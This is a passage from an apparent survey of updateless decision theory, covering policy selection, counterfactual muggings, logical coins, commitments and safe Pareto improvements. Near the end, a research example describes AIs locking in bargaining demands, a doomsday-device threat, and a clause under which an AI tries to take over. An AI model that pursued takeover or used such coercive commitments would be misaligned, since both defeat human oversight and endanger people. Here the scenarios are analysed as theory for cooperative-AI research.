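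If she pauses the inductor too late, it has already computed the digit or the prediction, and she loses these benefits. If she pauses it too early, she chooses her policy using beliefs that may be nearly worthless. Demski's follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), says that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about how good early beliefs are. She could choose a policy of thinking longer before committing, but only if her early beliefs were good enough for her to recognize how bad they were.

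Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on choosing *f*. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which the inductor's beliefs after only *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps determine how to use its beliefs after *f*(*n*) steps. Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. Soto added that more stages give more protection against learning the wrong thing but also let an even more ignorant reasoner make the first decision. He thinks no general solution is possible, because it would require already knowing which information to update on. He concludes that people should study which delays suit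 human priors and the actual world.

In some problems, no choice of *f* works. In Troll Bridge, for example, the agent occasionally acts at random in order to learn. She gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if she crosses at random, and only then, a troll blows up the bridge and she gets 0. She should cross whenever she isn't acting at random, but Demski sketches an argument that she will eventually refuse to. She can prove that if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, she can therefore prove that crossing yields 0. She eventually finds this proof as long as *f* keeps growing.

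Another drawback is that she cannot change the policy once she has chosen it. Demski would have preferred a system that could go on thinking about which policy to use. Soto describes one called *slow-learning policy selection*. A small, quick reasoner recommends policies to a larger one, as before, but the small reasoner also learns, much more slowly than the large one. If the small reasoner thinks that paying the mugger is right, the large one pays for a long time, even after it knows how the coin fell. Eventually the small reasoner may change its mind, and the large one then stops paying. This is close to Eventual Learning with a slowly growing *f*. Soto thinks slow-learning policy selection describes real agents better than full updatelessness does, and that any problem it fails to solve is unsolvable in principle.

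### Learning which prior is correct

One reason to delay is that an agent's first prior may be bad. Another, Demski argues, is that the agent may not know which prior it should use. He imagines that people know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI to pursue it, but still have to give it a prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will sacrifice things people care about for worlds they don't believe in. If the prior already includes too much knowledge, the AI will turn down bargains they would endorse. It seems best to give the AI the human prior, but nobody can write that down.

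Suppose the builders have narrowed the prior down to two candidates and the AI will be able to work out which is right. Acting on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic by the standards of the right one, so the builders would want the AI to update on which one that is. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still finding out which prior they endorse and so shouldn't commit to their present guess. His view resembles Meacham's second formula, under which evidence about one's prior changes how one ranks strategies. But Meacham's agent tries to recover the credences she started with, while Demski's tries to find the ones she ought to have.

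One reader objected that the AI could find out what people value without updating. Suppose the AI is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing. If the AI's prior gives the two hypotheses equal probability, always making rainbows has an expected value of 50 and always making puppies has an expected value of 45. Finding out what people value and then making it has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, so a fully updateless AI would do that.

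Demski replied with what he calls *nosy neighbors*, hypotheses on which events in other possible worlds also matter. Suppose that if rainbows are valuable, they are just as valuable in the world where people value puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × 200 = 100, while making what people value is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. The reader doubted that such hypotheses make sense. Demski answered that they don't have to, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning.

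Soto saw no reason why another agent couldn't punish people for updating on which beliefs they endorse, just as one could punish them for updating on a coin flip. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, provided the resulting theory still behaved fairly sanely if it did. This assumption is reasonable for developing a theory, but it means that the line between the two kinds of updating depends partly on what other agents happen to reward.

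### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and a forum writer called Diffractor each suggested to Demski that the hypotheses in an agent's prior could bargain over her policy. The policy might then do little to meet the demands of a hypothesis such as Lizard World if those demands were excessive.

Demski illustrates the idea with a mugger who uses the same coin on five visits. The agent has $500 and chooses the number of payments that maximises her final wealth after heads multiplied by her final wealth after tails, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

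| Payments | Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses, although five payments would give her the most money on average.

A fully updateless agent would also behave this way if she valued money less the more of it she had, so the behaviour does not require a compromise between updating and not updating. With a fair coin, maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The agent stops paying because she is running out of money, not because of how long ago the coin was tossed. If she had started with $100,000, she would have paid all five times.

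The example also assumes that both sides would end up with nothing if they failed to agree. If the agent would instead keep her $500 without an agreement, the heads side has no reason to agree to pay, since it would only lose. Demski acknowledges that the side that pays gets nothing in return, and suggests that its payments might be part of a larger bargain in which it gains elsewhere. He calls the whole idea hand-wavy and leaves open whether a sensible version exists.

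### Does delay throw away good reasons?

Demski ends with an imaginary critic, who says that an updateless agent acts differently from an updateful one only when she has a good reason, which is that her action affects what happens in some other possible world. Eventual Learning requires her to ignore that reason once it is old enough. Demski answers that the reason is good only if the agent's prior is good. A real agent's prior is not guaranteed to be good, unlike the prior in a textbook problem, which is correct by stipulation.

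The critic replies that she has nothing better to go on than her own prior, and cites the philosopher Ben Levinstein's argument that an agent tends to judge her own credences the most useful to act on. Demski points out that this applies only to rival credences that the agent can write down in full. She can consistently expect her future credences to be better than her present ones, because she doesn't yet know what they will be. The critic says that the agent could then treat those credences as further evidence without replacing her prior. Demski replies that a limited mind may be unable to represent everything that a later and larger version of itself might believe.

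The critic's other objection is that an agent who updates late will want to rewrite herself. Suppose she updates on everything after ten weeks, and a predictor tosses a coin today. If it lands heads, the predictor will ask her for $100 in week 11. If it lands tails, the predictor will give her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Under her current prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. But she foresees that by week 11 she will have updated on the toss and will refuse to pay, so she would give up to $4,950 now for a way to bind herself to paying. Even if she sees the coin land heads, she will want to bind herself until the ten weeks are up, because she won't yet have updated on the result. A longer delay doesn't remove the problem, since the predictor can wait longer too.

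Demski replied in 2024 that full updatelessness might be no more stable. He knew of no theorem showing that fully updateless agents would keep their own design, and he expected an agent with a broad prior to rewrite herself out of ignorance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since proved several such theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They say a design *tiles* if agents who have it aren't motivated to change it.

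The simplest theorem covers an agent who chooses her whole policy at once. It assumes *policy fairness*: the value of a policy, judged by her prior, depends only on her outward behaviour and not on how she produces it. Every policy that involves rewriting herself has an alternative that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Fairness makes the two equally good, so she never strictly prefers to rewrite herself. Fairness also excludes Finnveden's counterexample, in which a parent's choice of successor has different correlations from the successor's own choice.

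Two more theorems cover an agent who chooses one act at a time, still by her original prior. She can fail to coordinate with herself, as Beauty does when she presses B only because she expects to press B on the other day, and she might want to rewrite herself to avoid the mistake. One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as hers overall, each of its acts also looks at least as good to her. The other assumes less about her overall policy. It doesn't require her to know what she will do later, only that she will follow the same rule. But it does assume that she can change only one of her future responses at a time, and that she won't underestimate how well her best future choice will turn out. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

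Demski's remark was therefore right in 2024 but is now out of date, and the critic's position is stronger. An agent can satisfy policy fairness even if her prior is bad. For example, an agent who believes in the lizards can satisfy it, because they reward people for their policies and not for how they think. She will then keep obeying imaginary lizards and see no reason to change. She might still rewrite herself if her broad prior also included beings who reward particular kinds of code, since fairness would then fail. The theorems also don't support Eventual Learning, because they assume that the agent uses a single prior throughout.

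But stability is a weak recommendation when it is judged by a bad prior. *Understanding Trust* describes the early beliefs of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible", and looks for a way to stop them doing harm without giving up updatelessness. It starts from a mugging much like the earlier one with the auxiliary bit, where an updateless agent should use a clue only if the predictor takes it as given. The predictor asks for $10 after heads, offers $100 after tails, and uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what she would do after the practice tosses she actually saw, she should pay when her estimate of the chance of heads is below 10/11. After eight heads in eight tosses, her estimate is 9/10, so she pays. After ten heads in ten tosses, it is 11/12, so she refuses. But if the predictor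 averages over all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should ignore them and pay.

Demski and colleagues would like a fully updateless agent to treat her own calculations in the same way, acting as if she had updated on them whenever it benefits her, so that she would need no fixed delay. They have conjectured which further conditions would produce such an agent but haven't proved it yet, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when someone learns only by thinking.

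## Updating on calculations but not on observations

An agent can learn by observing or by calculating, and Demski's delays apply to both. In a reply to Soto, a commenter suggested that the agent should update at once on whatever she computes but be updateless about what she observes. In the general scheme, *g* is then everything she has calculated so far, excluding her observations.

The first of the commenter's two reasons is that such an agent can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems common in the real world. In these problems, the temptation to defect usually comes from something the agent sees. The hitchhiker sees that he has reached town, and the agent with the transparent boxes sees the $1 million. If neither updates on what they see, the hitchhiker pays his driver and the other agent leaves the $1,000 behind.

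The other reason is that the rule never discourages clear thinking. An agent who is also updateless about mathematics may have to follow a policy she chose before working out anything about her situation. The commenter thought that ignoring what one knows of mathematics caused so many difficulties that updating on all of it looked better. Commitment races would then end reasonably, because agents would act on what they worked out about one another.

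### The trillionth digit of pi

The rule's drawback shows up in counterfactual muggings with a logical coin. In Soto's example, the coin is the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $1,000 if it is odd, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid if asked. The digit is even, but the agent hasn't computed it. The predictor's request reveals that the digit is even, but the request is an observation, so it doesn't change how she ranks policies. Based on her calculations alone, the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, so paying has the usual expected value of $450, and she pays.

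If she has a faster computer and works out that the digit is even, she conditions on that. Paying is now worth −$100, so she refuses. A predictor that foresees this won't reward her if the digit is odd, so the deal is worth nothing to her before she starts computing. She could have secured the $450 by committing to pay before computing the digit, or by not computing it.

So the rule can discourage thinking after all. Suppose the agent will also appear on a quiz show that offers $200 for naming the digit's parity. A guess is worth $100 on average, so computing the digit gains her $100 on the show but loses her $450 with the mugger, and she would rather not know it. A fully updateless agent can compute the digit, win the quiz and still pay the mugger. Yudkowsky argued more generally in his reply to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning something doesn't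 stop her from coordinating with her other possible selves. The commenter's claim holds only in the narrower sense that an agent who has worked something out never has to choose as if she hadn't.

The commenter accepted that the rule loses some money. Muggings about mathematics seem rare, and an agent who expects one can prepare for it, for example by building another agent that will pay. An EDT agent would do the same in a world full of transparent boxes. Soto answered that she would have to choose her commitment before thinking much, so it might be a bad one. This matters less if she can foresee the exact offer, because she can then commit to paying that one mugger and use the digit freely everywhere else. But agents seldom know which situations are coming or which facts will matter.

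### Is there a line between calculating and observing?

Soto also doubted that there is a sharp boundary between computed and observed information. He inferred this from "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", in which the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp boundary between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. Soto was still willing to suppose that advanced AIs would all classify information as computed or observed in the same way.

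The commenter thought the distinction between calculations and observations was clear. An agent has a prior over universes and a channel through which observations reach her. Whatever comes through the channel is an observation, and whatever she does internally is a calculation. Another participant drew the distinction by subject matter instead. A mathematical question has only one possible answer, and someone with unlimited computing power could find it without looking at the world, but she would still need observations to learn which of many possible worlds she was in.

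These two answers conflict when the agent reads the digit in a published table. The digit came through the channel, so by the commenter's definition she has only observed it, and she still pays. If the distinction instead depends on subject matter, she has learned a mathematical fact, so she updates and refuses. She would then refuse in every mugging of this kind, because she can infer the parity from the request itself.

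Under the commenter's definition, the agent's choice depends on what counts as part of her. She keeps her $100 if she works out the digit in her head, but pays if she reads it off a pocket calculator. The definition leaves unclear what an AI should do if it sends the calculation to another machine, or saves the result to a disk and reads it back later.

Physical coins raise a similar question. In a discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, one participant held that algorithms can simulate everything physical, so a physical picture of the world is a special case of an algorithmic one. If that is right, the result of a coin toss is also the output of a calculation, though one that nobody can carry out in practice. DiGiovanni took the distinction between the two pictures as given and said it needn't be mathematically precise to be useful. The commenter could say the same about calculation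 and observation, since most cases are clear. That wouldn't fully answer the pocket calculator example, because people can agree on how the agent learned the digit and still wonder why it should affect whether she pays.

### Opponents who draw the line elsewhere

Soto's other objection was that some agents might not follow the rule. He would happily update on calculations if he were sure that everyone else did. But others might gain by committing themselves before they calculate, and he thought it fairly unlikely that all superintelligent AIs would refrain. He added that it wouldn't help to say they should all use the correct decision theory, because they may disagree about which one that is.

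The commenter thought agents could talk through any differences in how they classify information, and didn't see why it would matter if some of them set mathematics aside. The commenter asked for a bargaining example in which doing so helps, since Soto's own examples seemed to show it leading to disaster.

Suppose that in the earlier game of Chicken, Bob plays Alice using a program that always dares. Alice has known the program's code from the outset but hasn't worked out what it does. She runs it, finds that Bob will dare, and swerves. She gets −1 and he gets 0, the highest payoff in the game. If Bob had expected her to dare regardless of what she calculated, he would have had no reason to choose that program. So if everyone updates on calculations, each player has a reason to commit early instead.

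Still, the example partly supports the commenter. If both drivers commit without calculating, they crash and each gets −10. Alice loses only 1, which is a fairly reasonable outcome for a commitment race, but the drawback is that others can easily make her give way.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Updating on calculations can also leave an agent worse off when there is no rival and no unlucky branch. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the version of Newcomb's problem that policy selection helps with, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She knows the predictor's program and can run it in full. The predictor can't run all of her reasoning, but it can work out some general facts about how she chooses.

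Suppose she updates on calculations. She runs the predictor's program and finds out what it predicted. If it predicted that she would take one box, the opaque box contains the million. If it predicted that she would take both, the opaque box is empty. In either case, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both. The predictor can work this out without following her whole calculation, because she makes the same choice whichever prediction she finds. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000.

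If she had settled on one box before running the program, as she would under policy selection, the predictor would have filled the box and she would have got $1 million. Updating on her calculation therefore costs her $999,000.

This weakens the claim that the rule loses money only in rare cases. Muggings that depend on distant digits may be rare, but people are often judged by others who think less hard than they do and rely on a rough idea of their character. An agent who can work out what such a person has concluded about her will be tempted to exploit it, and that person may know this.

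### Dividing cases by who gains

*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests a different distinction, based on who gains from updateless reasoning. Demski calls a case *all-upside* if the deciding agent gains, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, and *mixed-upside* if another possible self gains, as in counterfactual mugging.

He later put the difference in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, a commitment replaces some possible outcomes with definitely better ones, no matter how the agent's probabilities change. In a mixed-upside case, the commitment is a gamble, and her prior determines whether the gamble is good. An agent could therefore be updateless in all-upside cases and update in the rest. Her choices would differ from those of the agent who updates only on calculations.

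| Problem | How the agent learns the tempting fact | If she updates only on calculations | If she is updateless only in all-upside cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | sees the million | takes one box | takes one box |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | computes the prediction | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Mugging with a coin | sees heads | pays | refuses |
| Mugging with a digit of pi | computes the digit | refuses | refuses |

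Demski thinks all-upside cases may allow strong guarantees of good performance, because the agent only has to recognise the better strategy and needn't trade one possible world against another. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handled these cases but didn't pay muggers. Mixed-upside cases seem to need a messier compromise, such as policy selection. He therefore suggests that an agent might use two mechanisms, one that works perfectly in all-upside cases and another with a weaker guarantee for the rest. He later told a reader that he still found the distinction useful but that it hadn't yet led to significant results.

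The distinction is less clean if the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. One in a hundred agents who take only the opaque box will find it empty, and such an agent can know in advance that hers is empty by running the predictor's program. She gives up $1,000 and gets nothing, while the agents the predictor judged correctly profit. She is in a position like that of the agent in Bomb. Taking one box is still the better policy on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, but it is now a gamble too. Someone who wants to be updateless only in all-upside cases must either exclude every fallible predictor or decide how rare the losers have to be.

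Another objection is that a theory limited to all-upside cases isn't reflectively stable, since its followers would rewrite themselves today to pay tomorrow's mugger. A reader of Demski's post concluded that studying such theories is a waste of time, because an AI wouldn't keep one for long. Demski replied that it might be impossible to combine full updatelessness with uncertainty about mathematics. If so, the right theory would have to achieve stability some other way, or one would have to give up stability and get its benefits another way.

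### How much mathematics to set aside

Demski's main difficulty is with logical coins. He wants the agent to ignore enough mathematics to pay the mugger, but not so much that she no longer understands the problem and acts at random. He sees no natural stopping point between the two. For example, if the mugging depends on whether some large number is prime, he asks how many of the usual shortcuts for recognising primes she should use.

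Suppose a predictor asks an agent for $100 if a particular ten-digit number is composite, and pays her $1,000 if it is prime and she would have paid had it been composite. Paying is better than refusing if her credence that the number is prime is above 1/11, or about 9.1%.

| What she takes into account | Credence that it is prime | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about primes | 50% | $450 |
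| how common ten-digit primes are | 4.5% | −$51 |
| also that the number is odd | 9.0% | −$1 |
| also that it isn't a multiple of 3 | 13.5% | $48 |
| its full factorisation | 0% | −$100 |

She pays, refuses twice, pays again and finally refuses, because of arithmetic she could do in a few minutes. An agent who updates on all her calculations at least doesn't have to choose a row, since she always uses the last one she has reached. But then whether she pays can depend on when the mugger arrives.

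A reader of Demski's post used programs that reason by proof to test the idea of setting aside only what is too hard for the agent to compute. The agent can find only short proofs, the predictor can also find medium ones, and determining the value of the logical coin takes a long proof. The predictor pays $10,000 if the coin favours the agent and it can prove that she would have handed over $100 if the coin had gone against her. The agent quickly proves that paying gives her −$100 if the coin goes against her and $10,000 if it favours her, a total of $9,900. Refusing would look better only if she could prove that the predictor would reward her anyway. She can't prove this, so she pays the $100.

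But the reader found a flaw in this result. The agent doesn't know that the coin is hard. For all she can prove, the predictor might settle the coin with a medium proof. If the coin then favoured her, the predictor could trivially prove that she would have paid in the other case, because that case would be impossible, and it would reward everyone. The agent therefore pays only because she can't work out what would happen if she refused. Demski replied that she might reasonably guess that a coin is hard, from experience or from cryptographers' assumptions. The reader accepted that this might work for an agent who reasons with probabilities.

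Finding a prior that leaves the right things uncertain can also be difficult. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a *universal inductor*, which assigns probabilities to strings of digits and favours those generated by simple rules. A short program can produce the digits of pi, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a more complicated one. So given enough early digits, a powerful universal inductor assigns the correct later digits a high probability, even without any information linking them to pi. An agent who uses these probabilities as her prior can't be updateless about a distant digit, because her prior already strongly favours the correct value.

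### Can a predictor change a calculation?

In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Diffractor uses universal inductors to draw a different lesson. Suppose an agent has computed the digit before she chooses her policy. If it is even, she refuses to pay. If it is odd, nobody will really ask her for money, so a policy of paying if asked costs her nothing and could earn her $1,000. If the predictor rewards this policy, her expected gain before she knows the digit is ½ × $1,000 = $500, which is $50 more than she would get by always paying.

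As with the two agents whose calculations the predictor overwrites, this works only if she still knows the real digit when the predictor simulates her. Diffractor thinks it is hard to remove that knowledge cleanly. A universal inductor draws on every efficient method of computing the digit, including encrypted calculations, approximations and programs that check themselves for tampering. To hide the real digit from all of these methods, the predictor would have to change the mathematics they use, then whatever depends on that, until it had changed all of mathematics. Some of these changes don't make sense. If the agent's procedure for choosing policies relies on a standard way of breaking down a matrix, there is no answer to what the procedure would do if matrices couldn't be broken down that way. Diffractor concludes that problems about logical coins have more to do with influencing the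 predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

This gives the commenter a better reason for separating calculations from observations than the one about clear thinking. A predictor can find out what an agent would do after heads by showing a copy of her a coin that has landed heads, leaving her reasoning alone, but it has to tamper with her reasoning to find out what she would do if a digit were different. A pocket calculator might matter because a predictor can easily fake its display. But some calculations are easy to fake too, such as one that a program does in a single place. On this account, the distinction depends on how hard it is to change a piece of information without disturbing the rest of the agent's thinking, which is a matter of degree.

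## Updating by default, with commitments for chosen situations

An agent could update on everything she sees and calculates, and bind herself in advance only for situations she foresees and would otherwise handle badly. She may then not need a general rule about which kinds of information to set aside. If she expects a counterfactual mugging tomorrow, she binds herself today to pay that mugger. In every other situation, she does what looks best given all her evidence.

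An agent who makes separate commitments uses Monday's beliefs only for what she committed to on Monday. If she makes another commitment on Friday, she bases it on everything she knows by then. If she instead froze her whole prior on Monday, she would still be using Monday's beliefs in ten years, on problems she hadn't imagined on Monday. In the general scheme, each commitment has its own *g*, containing whatever she knew when she made it. Where she has made no commitment, *g* is all her evidence.

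### Partial strategies

Meacham models such commitments formally in a footnote. He represents the agent's future as a tree in which each node is a decision problem and each branch from it is an act. A *partial strategy* prescribes acts for only some of these problems, unlike a comprehensive strategy. An agent performs a *partially binding act* when she binds herself to a partial strategy. The act takes her to a copy of the original tree with the branches that conflict with the strategy removed, and she makes all her other decisions when she reaches them.

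In Parfit's Hitchhiker, for example, the traveller's decision tree branches at the cash machine in town, where she either pays the driver his $1,000 or keeps the money. While still in the desert, she can remove the option of keeping the money and leave her other choices open, such as where to have dinner that night.

Suppose she values being rescued at $1 million, and the driver judges correctly 99% of the time whether a traveller will pay. If she binds herself, her expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If she doesn't, she won't pay once she reaches town, so she gets a lift only if the driver misjudges her, and her expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

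Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who has bound herself makes no decision when the time comes; she only carries out her plan. He thinks nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but a rational agent who had the chance to bind herself before the prediction might still take one.

A commitment in Meacham's model can also be very narrow. A decision problem there includes the agent's exact credences, so a strategy that covers only one problem doesn't apply if she reaches town with slightly different credences from those she expected. A useful commitment has to cover a whole class of problems, such as every case in which this driver has brought her to town. But then it may also cover cases she would have wanted to exclude, such as one where she discovers that the driver sabotaged her car.

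One remedy is to make commitments costly to break instead of unbreakable. If the traveller will forfeit a $1,500 bond by not paying, she has no reason to break her word to save $1,000. She can still break it if she learns that paying would cost her $50,000. Many contracts work this way, since a party who breaks one owes damages, and the two sides can agree to change the terms. But revision can't be too easy, because the driver would leave her in the desert if she could cancel the bond for free at the cash machine.

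### One blanket commitment or several narrow ones

In *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, Elias Schmied recommends a much broader commitment. He asks readers to resolve, on the count of three, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. He calls this the "great commitment" and considers it tautologically good. He thinks people can make this commitment, much as they can get up early because they told themselves to the night before.

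Schwarz doubts that people should bind themselves before they know which problems they will face. In a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but those who had committed to one-boxing in the ordinary problem get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. If both predictors are infallible, a commitment to one-boxing gains $999,000 in the ordinary problem and loses $1 million in Newcomb's Revenge. The commitment is therefore worth making only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to face the ordinary problem, and Schwarz sees no reason to assume that she is.

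A commenter answered that people constantly judge others' character to decide whether to trust them, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so their problems may be less like Newcomb's than they seem. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), similarly argues that most supposed everyday examples are not Newcomb-like given what the agent already knows.

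Schmied could say that the great commitment would require two-boxing if the second predictor were more likely. The commitment would then still be tautological, but what it requires would depend on how likely the agent thinks each kind of predictor is, so a commitment made with a bad prior will bind her to bad acts.

At the usual stakes, a blanket commitment to pay in counterfactual muggings is worth $450 per mugging. Suppose an agent can foresee 80% of the muggings she might face and commits to paying only in those. Her narrow commitments are worth 0.8 × $450 = $360, so she gives up $90. Now suppose the blanket commitment has a probability *q* of resting on a mistaken prior, and the mistake would cost *L*. The blanket commitment is then worth $450 − *qL*, and the narrow ones are better if *qL* is more than $90. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, *L* has to be more than $9,000 for the narrow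 commitments to be better.

This assumes that narrow commitments avoid the entire loss from the mistake. If they still incur a fraction *s* of the expected loss, they are worth $360 − *s* × *qL*, and they are better than broad ones only if *qL* exceeds $90/(1 − *s*). If *s* is one half, the threshold doubles to $180. If the mistake affects foreseen and unforeseen muggings equally, *s* is 0.8 and the threshold is $450, where neither kind of commitment is worth making. The case for narrow commitments therefore depends on the agent's beliefs being more reliable about situations she has thought about than about those she hasn't.

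They often will be. If the agent in Demski's Lizard World example had updated on being on Earth before committing to pay tomorrow's mugger, the lizards would have had no influence on what she did. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if she simply wants to maximise expected value by some prior, but he denies that this settles whether she should be updateless.

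### Situations nobody foresaw

The $90 loss comes from the muggings that the agent didn't foresee. Schmied thinks this is a general weakness of plans and rules, which he regards as imperfect approximations of the ideal of working out the right commitment afresh in every situation. He gives the example of a mugging with a deterministic coin. If the agent didn't anticipate the offer, she can no longer count the other result as possible once she hears how the coin landed, so she refuses.

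In Nesov's view, an updateless policy isn't a collection of commitments in any ordinary sense, because it settles every detail of how the agent will respond to every possible observation. Even twenty yes-or-no observations can combine in more than a million ways, so nobody could match full updatelessness by writing a separate commitment for each combination.

The agent doesn't need a commitment for every situation, as long as updating gives the right answer in most of them, as it does when she bets on balls drawn from an urn. She needs commitments only where what she does in one situation affects her payoff in another. But in those situations somebody has studied how she would behave, and she may not find out until it is too late to commit.

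A prediction may also come before a follower of CDT has any chance to commit herself, and then she has the same limitation as the son of CDT. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has studied them closely enough before they made the great commitment. A predictor would have to tell whether someone was going to make that commitment or adopt functional decision theory outright, and the two are very similar.

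That may be true of people today, but it doesn't help with Nesov's original mugging, where the agent hears of the offer only after the coin has landed. An updateful agent who made no commitment keeps her $100. Whether she is making a mistake depends on whether a commitment she *would* have made has any authority over her.

### Does a commitment bind someone who never made it?

The forum writer Chris Leong pressed this question in a long exchange with Demski. Leong accepted that people should commit to paying in future muggings, but asked why someone who already faces a mugging, and never committed to pay, should act as though she had.

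Leong contrasted the mugging with Newcomb's problem, where an agent who acts as though she had committed to taking one box will usually find the million, just as if she really had. In the mugging, the agent wants to find that she was *not* committed, and she will find this if she refuses to pay. Leong also considered a version with higher stakes, in which the mugger wants to cut off her hand and would have saved her life if the coin had landed the other way. He asked why a commitment that she would have made, but didn't, should matter to her then.

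Demski replied that the purpose of decision theory is to work out in advance how to act. Anyone who thinks about counterfactual mugging before facing it can see that paying is the better policy, and so has a reason to prefer ways of reasoning that lead to paying. If she later drops that conclusion because she has seen how the coin landed, she is using principles that she considered mistaken beforehand.

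Leong thought this was circular, because paying does better on average only if the average includes the world where the coin landed the other way, and whether to count that world is the question in dispute. Demski answered that leaving that world out assumes updateful reasoning from the start. He added that agents who assess decision theories by what their own theory recommends in the moment will endorse the theory they already follow, whether CDT or EDT.

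Leong and Demski each seem right about the other's argument. Demski's reason for paying applies to someone who has thought about muggings beforehand, but Leong had stipulated an agent who hasn't. Demski denied that this agent tells us much, since real agents always have some history of learning or design. He accepted that an agent might refuse a few muggings before settling on paying, and said these early refusals can't be called absolutely right or wrong.

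Leong had by then come to favour updateless reasoning for a different reason, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. In his problem, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays a prize if it predicts that the agent would also have paid after the other result. If the prize is $1,000, someone who would pay after either result gains $900, while someone who would refuse after either gets nothing. The updateful agent does worse however the coin lands, so she can't defend refusing by saying that only the actual world matters. It is easier to justify paying here than in ordinary counterfactual mugging, where refusing leaves her $100 better off after heads. A follower of EDT might pay in Leong's problem without being updateless, if paying after heads is evidence that she would have paid after tails.

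DiGiovanni defends the updateful view in an exchange with Wei Dai. Dai found it puzzling that someone who cares only about the real world would want to bind her later self, who will know more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the later self also has different incentives. In the desert, the traveller gains if the driver predicts that she will pay, but at the cash machine she gains by keeping her money. On this view, binding resolves a conflict between two selves with different information, and if the earlier self made no binding commitment, the later self has no obligation to do what the earlier one wanted.

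### How long can she wait?

An agent who has to make real commitments would like to learn as much as possible first. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, she can wait until the driver pulls over. In a counterfactual mugging, she has to commit before the predictor examines her if she follows CDT, but she can wait until just before she learns the result of the toss if she follows EDT.

Suppose she thinks the mugger's coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 95% chance of heads, and tomorrow she will find out which. If she commits today to paying, her expected gain is $202.50, the same as for the agent who couldn't remember which of these two priors she had held. If she waits and commits only if the coin is fair, her expected gain is ½ × $450 = $225, provided the predictor takes the coin's actual bias as given. Waiting is better if the chance of missing the deadline is below 10%.

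She may have trouble estimating that chance, since a predictor can examine her without telling her. Waiting is even riskier in a commitment race, because her opponents may already have committed to something she has to accept.

### Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

An agent can commit early and still respond to what others do if she makes her commitment conditional. For example, she might commit to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has made the same commitment. DiGiovanni thinks conditional commitments let agents allow for basic contingencies, but don't remove the incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's.

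The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the problem with two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, both may lock in the demand and end up in conflict. Each could instead promise to back down if it discovers an incompatible commitment. But an AI that makes this promise invites the other to demand more, so it may prefer to commit unconditionally.

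Safe Pareto improvements make such clashes less harmful without determining who should back down. If *p* stands for the programs the agents would otherwise use to bargain, a safe Pareto improvement is a change *f* under which all the agents do at least as well with *f*(*p*) as with *p*, for every *p* in some range. The definition contains no probabilities, so an agent can recognise such an improvement without trusting her prior about how the others will bargain.

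In one of the Center's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause, which applies only if both have adopted it, saying that if negotiations fail, it will try to take over without using doomsday devices. The clause makes a difference only when their demands are incompatible, in which case both sides avoid the worst outcome. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* explains why such a clause is useful when players don't know, or won't reveal, how they expect the game to go without it.

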